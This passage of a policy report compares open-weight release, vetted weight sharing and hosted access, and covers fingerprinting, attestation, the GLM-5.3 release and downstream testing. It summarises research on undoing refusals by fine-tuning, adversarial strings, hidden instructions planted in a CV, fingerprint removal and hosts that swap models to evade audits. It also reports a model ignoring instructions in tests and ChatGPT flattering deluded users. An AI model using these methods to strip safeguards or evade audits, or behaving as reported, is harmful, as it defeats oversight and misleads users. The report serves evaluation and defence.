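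The claim that open weights make software more varied has less support. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to make products more varied and so less likely to fail in the same way. Tse and colleagues warn that many products may be built on a few popular public models and inherit the same biases and weaknesses, with no host able to fix them all at once. Both effects are possible, because fine-tuning can change how a product behaves without removing an inherited flaw. Even when weights are published, the few organisations that can afford to train large models still decide whether to train and release the next one.

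### Who can afford to run a large model

Users can shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely and often makes the model less accurate. But even at half a byte per weight, Mistral's trillion-parameter model would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, too much for an ordinary personal computer.

Tse and colleagues agree that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the risk of malicious use at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But these requirements also exclude many of the small firms, charities and universities that advocates hope to help. Advocates can't fairly cite the requirements as protection against criminals and ignore them when estimating who would benefit.

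One reader raised this problem in the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, asking whether a much smaller model would be of any use to a company that came under attack and had no rack of expensive servers. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could do the job on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, and that this "does not cost a fortune". Neither gave any measurements.

Many users don't need the largest models. Some East African farmers, for example, diagnose cassava disease offline with a model that fits on a phone. Users who do need a large model can rent it from a hosting company, which spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. They give up some of the privacy and independence that publication offers, but they can move to another host and keep using the same model. They couldn't do that if only one provider had the weights.

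Publishing the weights makes cost less of an obstacle to scrutiny. A research group can rent machines for a week, test a public model and publish its findings. A small firm that could never afford those machines can still read the results before choosing a model.

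## The case for sharing the weights with selected recipients only

Under restricted sharing, a hospital or research group can have its own copy of the weights without the provider publishing them. The provider gives copies only to recipients it has checked, on terms they have agreed to, and keeps a list of who holds them. When something goes wrong, the provider knows whom to contact, which it would not after a public release.

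Sharing weights with selected recipients suits a model that seems too risky to publish but that outsiders ought to examine more closely than an API allows. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open, but for a frontier model that exceeds agreed safety thresholds and has clear scientific benefits, they suggest a verified-access programme, in which only researchers with credentials can download the weights. Their examples of such programmes are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds similar data on British volunteers. Both restrict access to trusted users and hold them to security standards. Other people could experiment with the model in sandboxes, without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these programmes need continuing funding and monitoring, and that some future models may be too dangerous to open at any level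 of access.

The comparison with medical archives is useful for procedure, but someone who steals a model's weights gets a working tool rather than information about people. One careless recipient can cause a leak like LLaMA's. The case for restricted sharing therefore depends on the terms that recipients accept and on whether the provider can enforce them technically.

### The terms of the contract

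The selected recipients might include a firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model and a university group that wants to test the same model for bias against older applicants.

The provider first has to vet the recipients. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders hosted access rather than copies of the weights, but much of its paperwork would suit weight sharing too. Applicants complete a form about their professional work and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI's terms make the answers and attestations part of the contract, so a false answer could put the customer in breach. A provider that has shared weights can't undo a bad approval by closing the account. It therefore needs to vet applicants' security as well as their intentions, because an honest laboratory could still leak the weights through carelessness.

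The contract then sets out the permitted uses. The university group needs permission to alter the model, because trying to remove the safeguards through training is one way to test how robust they are. It also needs the right to publish its results without the provider's consent, so that the provider can't suppress unfavorable ones. The recruitment firm needs permission to fine-tune the model and sell the resulting tool, but not to pass the weights on to its clients. If the recipients hold ordinary copies of the weights, the provider can enforce these terms only through legal action.

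Security requirements cover how the recipient stores and handles the copy. RAND, an American research organisation, lists encrypting the weights in storage and in transit as a protective measure. A contract might also limit how many people can access the weights, or require keeping them on a machine with no internet connection. These measures cost money, and a small recruitment firm might well decide that an API is cheaper than a secure server.

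Inspection rights let the provider check that the recipient is keeping its promises. An inspector might compare the server's logs with the list of authorised users, or look for undeclared copies. But the firm's server also holds applicants' CVs, and the university group may not want the provider to read unpublished findings about the provider's own product. Both would probably prefer an outside auditor who must report only on security. No inspector can rule out a copy elsewhere, because even Mistral's trillion-parameter model would fit on a large portable drive.

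The recipient also has to report incidents, such as a break-in, a missing disk or a dangerous fault in the model. A fault that one recipient finds may exist in every copy, so the provider can warn the others and send them a corrected version. The provider can rely less on recipients to report lost weights, because they may fear losing the contract. A sensible contract would penalise a late report much more heavily than a prompt one.

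When the contract ends, the recipient must delete the weights, including backups and any versions it fine-tuned. The provider has little way to verify that it has done so. Deletion can also make it harder to hold the recipient accountable. For example, a recruitment firm that has deleted its weights can no longer produce the version that scored a rejected applicant. The contract could address this by having a third party keep a sealed copy.

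### Marking each copy

Fingerprinting gives each recipient's copy its own hidden mark, so that if a copy turns up online, the provider can tell whose it was. One method changes some of the weights by amounts too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. Another trains each copy to give odd replies to certain secret prompts. With 20 such prompts, each of which can get either an odd or an ordinary reply, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. A provider with 50 recipients can therefore choose patterns that differ in many places, and can still identify the right recipient if a copy has lost two or three of its odd replies. The provider can also send the secret prompts to a chatbot it suspects of running a leaked copy, without needing the chatbot's weights.

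A fingerprint doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. In 2024, a copy of a model that Mistral had given to an early customer leaked, even though the company had watermarked it. A fingerprint also helps only if the provider finds the leaked copy, which is unlikely when a criminal runs the model privately.

People can also remove marks. Further fine-tuning may overwrite them, and two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ and average the differences away. Özcan and colleagues accept that people can still get round current tracing and watermarking techniques, and want more research on these techniques.

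Even an intact fingerprint identifies only the recipient whose copy leaked. It can't show whether an employee leaked the copy or an intruder stole it. It also isn't conclusive if the recipient denies responsibility, because the provider made the marks and could have leaked the marked copy itself. The evidence would be stronger if the provider had deposited a record of the marks with a third party and deleted its own copy of each marked version after delivery.

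Digital signatures do a different job from fingerprints, though people sometimes confuse the two. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes a signature on a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The signature lets a recipient check that the model is the one the provider signed. It can't be used to trace a leak, because every recipient of the same file has the same signature and a leaker can leave it out. The draft therefore excludes fingerprinting and watermarking.

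### Running a model the recipient cannot read

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights when the model runs, because the machine has to decrypt them into its memory, where an administrator may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the hardware protects even from the machine's administrator. NHIMG's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights* names two technologies that create such an environment, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

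A provider could use it like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the recipient and keeps the key.
2. The recipient starts a trusted execution environment on suitable hardware and loads the software that both sides have agreed on.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of that software and signs a statement of what is running. This step is called attestation.
4. The provider's key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hash matches an approved version of the software.
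5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the key in a form that only this environment can open, and the software inside decrypts the weights.
6. The recipient sends in its queries and receives the answers. Its data never leave its own machines.
7. After an agreed period the key expires, and the software erases it along with the decrypted weights. To continue, the recipient has to go through attestation again. If the contract has ended, the provider refuses, and the recipient has only a file it can't read.

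A key that expires is much better than a promise to delete the weights. But it works only if the approved software erases the key on time, and it has no effect on weights that somebody extracted before then.

The hash check can also protect the provider's other safeguards. If the approved software includes a filter against dangerous requests, a recipient who removes the filter changes the hash, and the provider's server will withhold the key. The recruitment firm could then run the model on its own premises but couldn't switch off the filter. The provider still wouldn't see the queries unless the software reported them, and many customers want their own copy to keep their queries private from the provider.

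Claims about how secure this is come partly from companies that sell it. Gururaj (2026), in *How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft*, describes a product of the security company Fortanix, which published the piece. Gururaj says that providers want cryptographic proof that no administrator can reach the weights, and presents the product as a way to supply it. Attestation proves only that certain software is running on certain hardware. The software may still contain a bug, and the hardware may have an undiscovered flaw. Gururaj acknowledges this and mentions side-channel attacks, in which attackers work out secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. Gururaj also says that the technology can slow large models down significantly and requires specialised hardware and expertise.

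The *Confidential Inference Paper*, a technical document on Anthropic's website, deals only with keeping a model confidential while it is answering queries. However secure the recipient's machine is, an insecure backup elsewhere would still expose the weights.

Researchers who study how a model arrives at its answers need to monitor and alter what happens inside it, and a locked copy prevents this. According to the *Confidential Inference Paper*, a trusted execution environment disables the debugging features they would use, such as breakpoints and traces. With a locked copy, the university group could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores, as it could through an API. But it could not trace how the age affects the model's internal computations, or retrain the model to see whether the bias goes away.

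The provider could approve software that reports certain internal measurements or runs the group's own analysis code next to the model. The group would then need permission for each new kind of experiment, which it had hoped to avoid by getting a copy. Each additional output could also leak information about the weights. A locked copy is therefore reasonable for a hospital or a bank, which mainly wants to keep its data on its own premises. Examiners need weights they can read, so with them the provider has to rely on vetting, guarded machines and the contract.

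### Closed models on customers' machines

Some closed models run outside their providers' own data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists there and at two other American national laboratories. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and has long experience of guarding secrets, so it is about as safe a recipient as a provider could find. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that a recruitment firm could get the same terms.

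Evidence from ordinary business is thinner. Gururaj cites a Gartner survey in which 68% of organisations said that model owners were reluctant to install proprietary models in customers' environments, for fear of losing their intellectual property. Fortanix sells a remedy for this reluctance, so it has an interest in the figure, but the reluctance is plausible because a provider that makes its money from a model has good reason not to leave copies on other companies' servers. Gururaj describes only one customer, a large financial institution that wanted to run a proprietary language model in its private cloud in 2023 to keep its transaction data from outsiders. Gururaj doesn't name the institution or say whether it succeeded.

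### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing its weights for two weeks, which at first looks like a period of restricted sharing. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives part of the background, stating that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended its training. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

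Accounts of who could use the model in those two weeks differ slightly. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described a limited release with trusted partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed an API and subscriptions from $18 a month. Both can be right if paying customers could use the model but its exploit features were reserved for vetted security partners, as eWeek reports.

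None of these accounts says that the partners held the weights. The "controlled environments" that Axios reported suggest machines that Z.ai ran or supervised. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* demonstrates the site's gating feature by reproducing the partners' application form as a gated repository, where someone reviews each request by hand before granting access. The page shows how a provider could control who downloads a model, but it is not evidence that Z.ai sent weights to anyone this way.

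GLM-5.3 was first available only through restricted hosted access, and its weights were later released publicly. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates the release to 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* dates it to 25 August. noze counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September.

The delay gave defenders some time. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws, although Z.ai may have reported some of them before the launch. Cornelißen thought outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved, but found it notable that a company known for quick releases had postponed one.

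Z.ai also kept a limited form of selection in the licence. A company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. noze points out that Z.ai alone decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Everyone else can use the model without a review, so the clause checks the biggest cloud companies but not a small criminal group. Whether a provider can enforce such terms on public weights is a separate problem.

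### Who chooses the examiners

With restricted sharing, a provider may still pick friendly examiners, perhaps without meaning to. People it already works with are easier to vet, and they have reasons to stay on good terms with it.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab to test GLM-5.3. These institutions are capable, and the long list of flaws they found in other companies' software with GLM-5.3 suggests that they tested the model seriously. But the testers may not have been free to say whether Z.ai should publish the model, or even have been asked.

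Several outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared only after its weights were public. Anthropic published its assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September, and noted that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had released its own on 17 September. The security research company Irregular released one a month later. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according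 to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

After publication, nobody needed Z.ai's permission to examine the model, but these findings came three to nine weeks too late to affect the decision. If these examiners had received copies in July, Z.ai could have taken their results into account. Restricted sharing makes that possible, but doesn't make it likely while the provider alone chooses who receives the weights.

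Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, doubt that companies will manage access well on their own, because managing it well may conflict with their duties to investors. They want companies to publish their criteria for widening, reducing or refusing access, and governments to consider requiring good practice by law. They also want support for people who lose access they relied on. They admit there is little evidence yet on how valuable different kinds of access are to different groups, partly because researchers have concentrated on public access and neglected auditors and governments.

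Published criteria would let a rejected applicant show that the provider had broken its own rules, but the provider would still be applying them. A better approach could follow the medical archives that Özcan and colleagues recommend as models. In dbGaP, committees at the US National Institutes of Health decide who may use the data, rather than the scientists who deposit them. A similar committee could choose a model's examiners, and the provider could be allowed to object to an applicant only on security grounds and in writing. Government safety institutes could have a right to a copy before release, so that no provider could exclude them.

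A committee might be slow, or might favour well-known universities over an unaffiliated researcher with a good idea, who could have simply downloaded a public model. It would also need a say in the terms of access, because a provider could otherwise accept its harshest critic as an examiner but supply a locked copy that expires in two weeks and require its own approval before anyone publishes the findings.

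## What a downstream developer can test with each kind of access

A recruitment firm that builds a tool on someone else's model needs to know whether the tool ranks applicants sensibly and fairly before employers rely on it. The firm's tests are limited by the access the model's provider gives it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists five kinds of access: sampling the model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, modifying those workings, and having information about how its developer built it.

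They then checked which kinds of access researchers had used for 66 AI safety papers. The researchers used only an API for five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' behaviour, and for none of the 25 papers on interpretability.

| Access | What the developer can do | Faults it can find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | Try requests inside the provider's product | Bad answers in the cases it tries | Rare faults, and the setting or filter behind an answer |
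| API, text only | Send thousands of requests automatically | Common errors, and different treatment of matched applicants | Very rare faults and their causes |
| API with token probabilities | See how likely the model was to write each piece of text | Small shifts in a decision, and rare outputs it can specify in advance | Harm in words it didn't think of |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Retrain the hosted model on its own examples | Abilities behind the refusals, and side effects of its own training | Where in the model a fault lies |
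| Full weights | Inspect or change any internal calculation | Hidden abilities, internal traces of bias, and failures that only an automated search turns up | Faults in the training data or in the provider's filters |

### Testing a plugin by hand

A plugin developer can install its own extension, type in requests as a recruiter would and read the answers. The developer will notice if the extension fetches the wrong job description or the summary leaves out half a CV. But it can't keep the provider's model version, hidden instructions and filters constant while changing one thing. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes ordinary users and outside auditors in a similar position, with a fixed interface and no control over how the service produces its answers.

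*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on API tests in place of product tests, even though a program can send the messages through the API. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two OpenAI models, half through the ChatGPT product and half through the API. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded the replies. The product tests required copying every message across by hand.

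In one study, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as in the chat product. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the product. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, so testing through the API made the product look safer than it was. The study used only 14 opening prompts, and its graders agreed only moderately. It also assumed that the API and the product used the same model, as OpenAI's documentation suggested. Even so, a plugin developer can't tell in advance whether an API test will overstate or understate harmful behaviour in the product.

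### Counting failures through an API

A firm that builds its product on an API doesn't have that problem, because it tests the same API its customers will use. It can test the model on thousands of CVs overnight. It can change only the applicant's name or age and compare the scores, or send one CV fifty times to see how much the answers vary. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers and heard that plain sampling was enough for many evaluations of behaviour. Some added that statistically significant results could cost too much for an academic laboratory.

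Detecting rare faults takes many tests. Suppose the tool fails on a fraction *p* of CVs, and the firm tests *n* CVs drawn independently from the same pool as its future applicants. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if the firm sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the firm needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

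The requests may be affordable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) costed their tests of GPT-4.1 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, 300,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, with summaries of 200 tokens, would cost about $1,600. Judging the summaries is harder, because a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 800 hours. Another model could do the judging, but if it misses one bad summary in ten, some of the firm's 300,000 apparently clean tests may be failures that it missed.

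The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble the ones in the test. Anyone looking for a weakness in the model breaks that assumption, such as an applicant who hides an instruction to it in white text at the bottom of a CV. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

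They have several other objections to audits that use only inputs and outputs. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, so a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. For example, the recruitment firm might change birth dates and find no effect, while the model infers age from graduation year. A provider that knows the test cases can correct its answers to them without fixing the flaw. And when a request to a hosted model is refused, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

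Asking the tool to explain its decisions doesn't help much either. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. If the tool's explanation for rejecting a 58-year-old is a lack of spreadsheet experience, the firm still doesn't know whether age mattered.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to run black-box tests, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, which a document about the system may not. The two positions are compatible. A black-box test that finds a biased score has found a real fault, whatever caused it. A clean result, which is what a firm trying to launch a product most wants, is less conclusive because the test may have missed a fault.

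### Reading the probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Some APIs return these probabilities along with the text.

With access to token probabilities, a developer can calculate how likely a specified output is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the developer is worried about one five-token phrase in its summaries. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, given the tokens before it, the chance of the whole phrase is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. The developer can calculate this directly if the API lets it supply the phrase and see the probability at each step. An API that lists only the 20 most likely tokens would be enough here, because at most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more at once. It might not list a token with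 a probability of 0.001.

That gives the chance of one phrase appearing after one CV. But a summary could mark an applicant down for age in many ways, such as by calling the person overqualified, set in their ways or unlikely to suit a young team. If 10,000 such wordings each had a chance of 1 in 100,000, one of them would appear in about one summary in ten. Nobody can list every such wording. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that possible 20-token strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe.

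An answer's probability is harder to measure when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability depends on that reasoning, which may differ each time. The firm would have to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the probability over them, so it would again need to send large numbers of requests.

The probabilities are most useful when the answer is short. Suppose the tool answers with one word, "shortlist" or "reject". The firm can see from the probabilities that changing an applicant's birth year lowers the chance of "shortlist" from 52% to 48%. With text alone, it would need about 2,400 answers for each version of the CV to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small.

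Many APIs don't return token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. Each endpoint is one host's version of one model, and only 164 (23%) returned probabilities. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) found that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, Google's Vertex AI for the top five, and Anthropic not at all.

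The data that would help a customer test a hosted model can also help a competitor copy parts of it, so providers have a reason to be careful about sharing it. Researchers have used such data to work out proprietary details of hosted models, including part of one model's weights. After they showed that a related API feature could reveal the full set of probabilities, several large providers removed or restricted the feature.

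### Fine-tuning the model to see what it knows

When a model refuses to answer, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to decline. The tester can find out by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of compliance. If it then answers correctly, it already had the knowledge. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten examples undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues recommend such tests for any model whose weights might leak or whose provider sells fine-tuning.

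The recruitment firm has a more ordinary use for fine-tuning. It wants to train the model on its clients' hiring records and needs to know what else the training changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and found that one pass through 1,000 examples detectably changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. A firm that tests only how well the fine-tuned model ranks accountants could easily miss a change in how it responds to an applicant who mentions a disability.

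The provider still chooses which models customers can fine-tune and how the training works, and it may reject the examples a tester needs to probe a refusal. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that providers didn't explain how fine-tuning through their APIs was done, which made the results hard to interpret. One researcher who studied how models respond to fine-tuning said a project would be impossible without practical access to it.

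### Examining the weights

With the weights, the firm can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change at any point in the model would alter the output. It can then use the gradient to search for an input that makes the tool fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that such searches often produce strings that look like nonsense to people, which a human tester would be unlikely to try and a random sample of CVs would be unlikely to contain. Some of these attacks also work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on an open-weight model. Customers of hosted models can therefore learn something from other people's work on open-weight models.

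The firm can also look inside the model for traces of a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. Black-box tests can only compare its answers to conservatives and liberals. With the weights, a tester can train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence of equal treatment than black-box tests can give.

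The recruitment firm could do the same for age. It would delete birth dates from a set of CVs, run the CVs through the model and see whether a classifier could recover the applicants' ages from the model's internal calculations. Even if the classifier succeeded, the firm still wouldn't know whether the model used that information. To find out, the firm could suppress the part of the calculation that represents age and see whether the scores changed, which requires being able to modify the model as well as inspect it. These methods are imperfect, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse a whole large model thoroughly.

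Che and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that access to the weights changes what a tester concludes. They used eight published methods to try to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 kinds of attack, five that changed the model's input and six that changed its weights or internal calculations.

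One of the best methods for removing knowledge cut the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The strongest input attack raised accuracy only to 28%, so a tester with only API access would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest attack on the model itself raised accuracy to 66%.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's private attacks on 60. The fine-tuning never took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. Only one removal method mostly resisted fine-tuning, and the models that method produced could barely write fluently.

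For a model whose weights are public, or may leak, 66% is the more relevant figure. Its meaning is less clear for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune. Che and colleagues compare their approach to testing a building with more weight than it will ever have to carry, and suggest that attacks on the model give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. That is reasonable for leaving a margin of safety, but it doesn't show that any prompt will ever get the hosted model to 66%. A provider that treated the figure as a forecast might hold back a model that was safe enough behind an API. All the models came from a single family and had eight billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

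Even full weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's behaviour by a kind of training it turned out never to have had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the time allowed for testing as a separate matter. A firm with its own copy of the weights can test the model for as long as it likes.

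### Models that change after the test

All these tests describe the model as it was on the day the firm tested it. A provider can change a hosted model afterwards, and the firm may not find out.

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same period. The drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had lost an ability, since it was partly due to the later version responding less well to prompts asking it to reason step by step. But a firm that relied on such prompts would have found the product worse either way.

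A model can give different answers to the same question, so some variation is only noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If a recruitment firm finds that 5% of its decisions have changed since last month, it can't blame an update until it knows how many would have changed anyway.

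Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger shift. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. OpenAI could point that name at a newer version at any time. This is convenient for customers who always want the latest model, but it is a poor choice for a developer who has just finished testing, because the results may not hold for the newer version.

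The provider can also change a product without changing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 involving altered hidden instructions in the version of Grok on the social network X. Testing the model's weights would have missed all three. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Checking whether a hosted model has changed can be very cheap if the API returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimated that it costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some hosts about earlier suspected changes,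 two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

The method can't show what changed, because a new graphics chip or a software update can shift the probabilities, just as a new model can. The recruitment firm could rerun its CV tests after an alert to check whether the change affected applicants.

The provider eventually retires the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) lists news reports that date the end of API access to GPT-4o to February 2026. A firm that had tested its tool on that model would have had to choose another and repeat its tests.

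A firm with its own copy of the weights avoids these problems, but it still has to monitor the software that runs the model. If an engineer switches to less precise weights to save memory, the firm has changed its model and should test it again.

### Hosts that run someone else's model

A firm that rents an open-weight model depends on the hosting company to run the model it asked for. The host can save money by storing the weights at lower precision or by sending some requests to a smaller model.

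In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from every endpoint. Because the weights were published, they could compare these with answers from the original model. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from it, including all of Perplexity's, and some hosts' versions were further from the original than a completely different model would have been. An error in the host's software could also cause a difference, so a difference doesn't prove cheating. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that the company saw no results before publication. Their code is public for anyone who wants to repeat the tests.

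Open-weight models also accounted for 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. About four in five of the endpoints they tracked belonged to companies that host open-weight models, so most of the changes would have been in open-weight models anyway. Still, these changes show that publishing the weights doesn't keep a hosted copy stable.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers of closed models, which sell cheap access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the provider doesn't offer them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Eleven failed a check of whether the answers matched the advertised model, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through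 the resellers. The check is probabilistic, so it can't prove which model answered, but a hospital would still have good reason to avoid a service that lost more than half of the model's accuracy.

Detecting a host that swaps models only some of the time is harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one way to do it. The customer sends 200 requests and uses its own copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer. The customer then allows for settings an honest host might have chosen and counts the answers that still look unusual.

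The test's false-alarm rate for honest hosts was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitution. The substitute in that setting was an earlier release of the same model, which is presumably hard to tell apart from the later one. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges, and the scoring took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

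The customer can run this test only because the advertised model's weights are public. With a closed model, the customer has no independent copy to compare with. It can compare a reseller's answers with those from the provider's official API, as Zhang and colleagues did, or compare today's answers with last month's. Neither comparison would reveal that the provider had been serving something other than the advertised model from the start.

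A determined host might evade many of these tests. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of full-precision models from those of less precise copies, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers also describe how a host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. They favour using token probabilities where the API offers them, but see more promise in trusted hardware, which a provider can also use to protect its weights on a customer's machine. If hosts agreed to use this hardware, it could give customers signed evidence of which model a host is running.

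### Fixed versions and research access

Providers can answer many of these complaints without handing over the weights, for example by offering a fixed version under its own name and promising not to change it. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked, over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 0.43 changes a year for each endpoint, or roughly one every two years. They did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so a customer that gets a model from another host can't assume that the developer's record applies there. A fixed version also lasts only until the provider retires it.

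A provider can also give researchers deeper access on its own machines. Bucknall and Trager recommend research APIs that offer token probabilities, stable model versions, flexible fine-tuning and clear information about which model the researcher is using. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run almost any white-box test remotely while the provider prevents them from copying the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could visit the provider's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

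Nearly everything in the last row of the table is possible in principle under such an arrangement. Casper and colleagues admit that designing an API that is flexible enough for auditors but doesn't let them reconstruct the model is still an open problem. The arrangement also helps the recruitment firm only indirectly. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, studied secure access to closed frontier models for evaluation companies and independent researchers, not for ordinary customers. The firm could read what these evaluators publish, but they are much more likely to test a model for help with cyberattacks than for bias against older accountants.

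### The parts outside the weights

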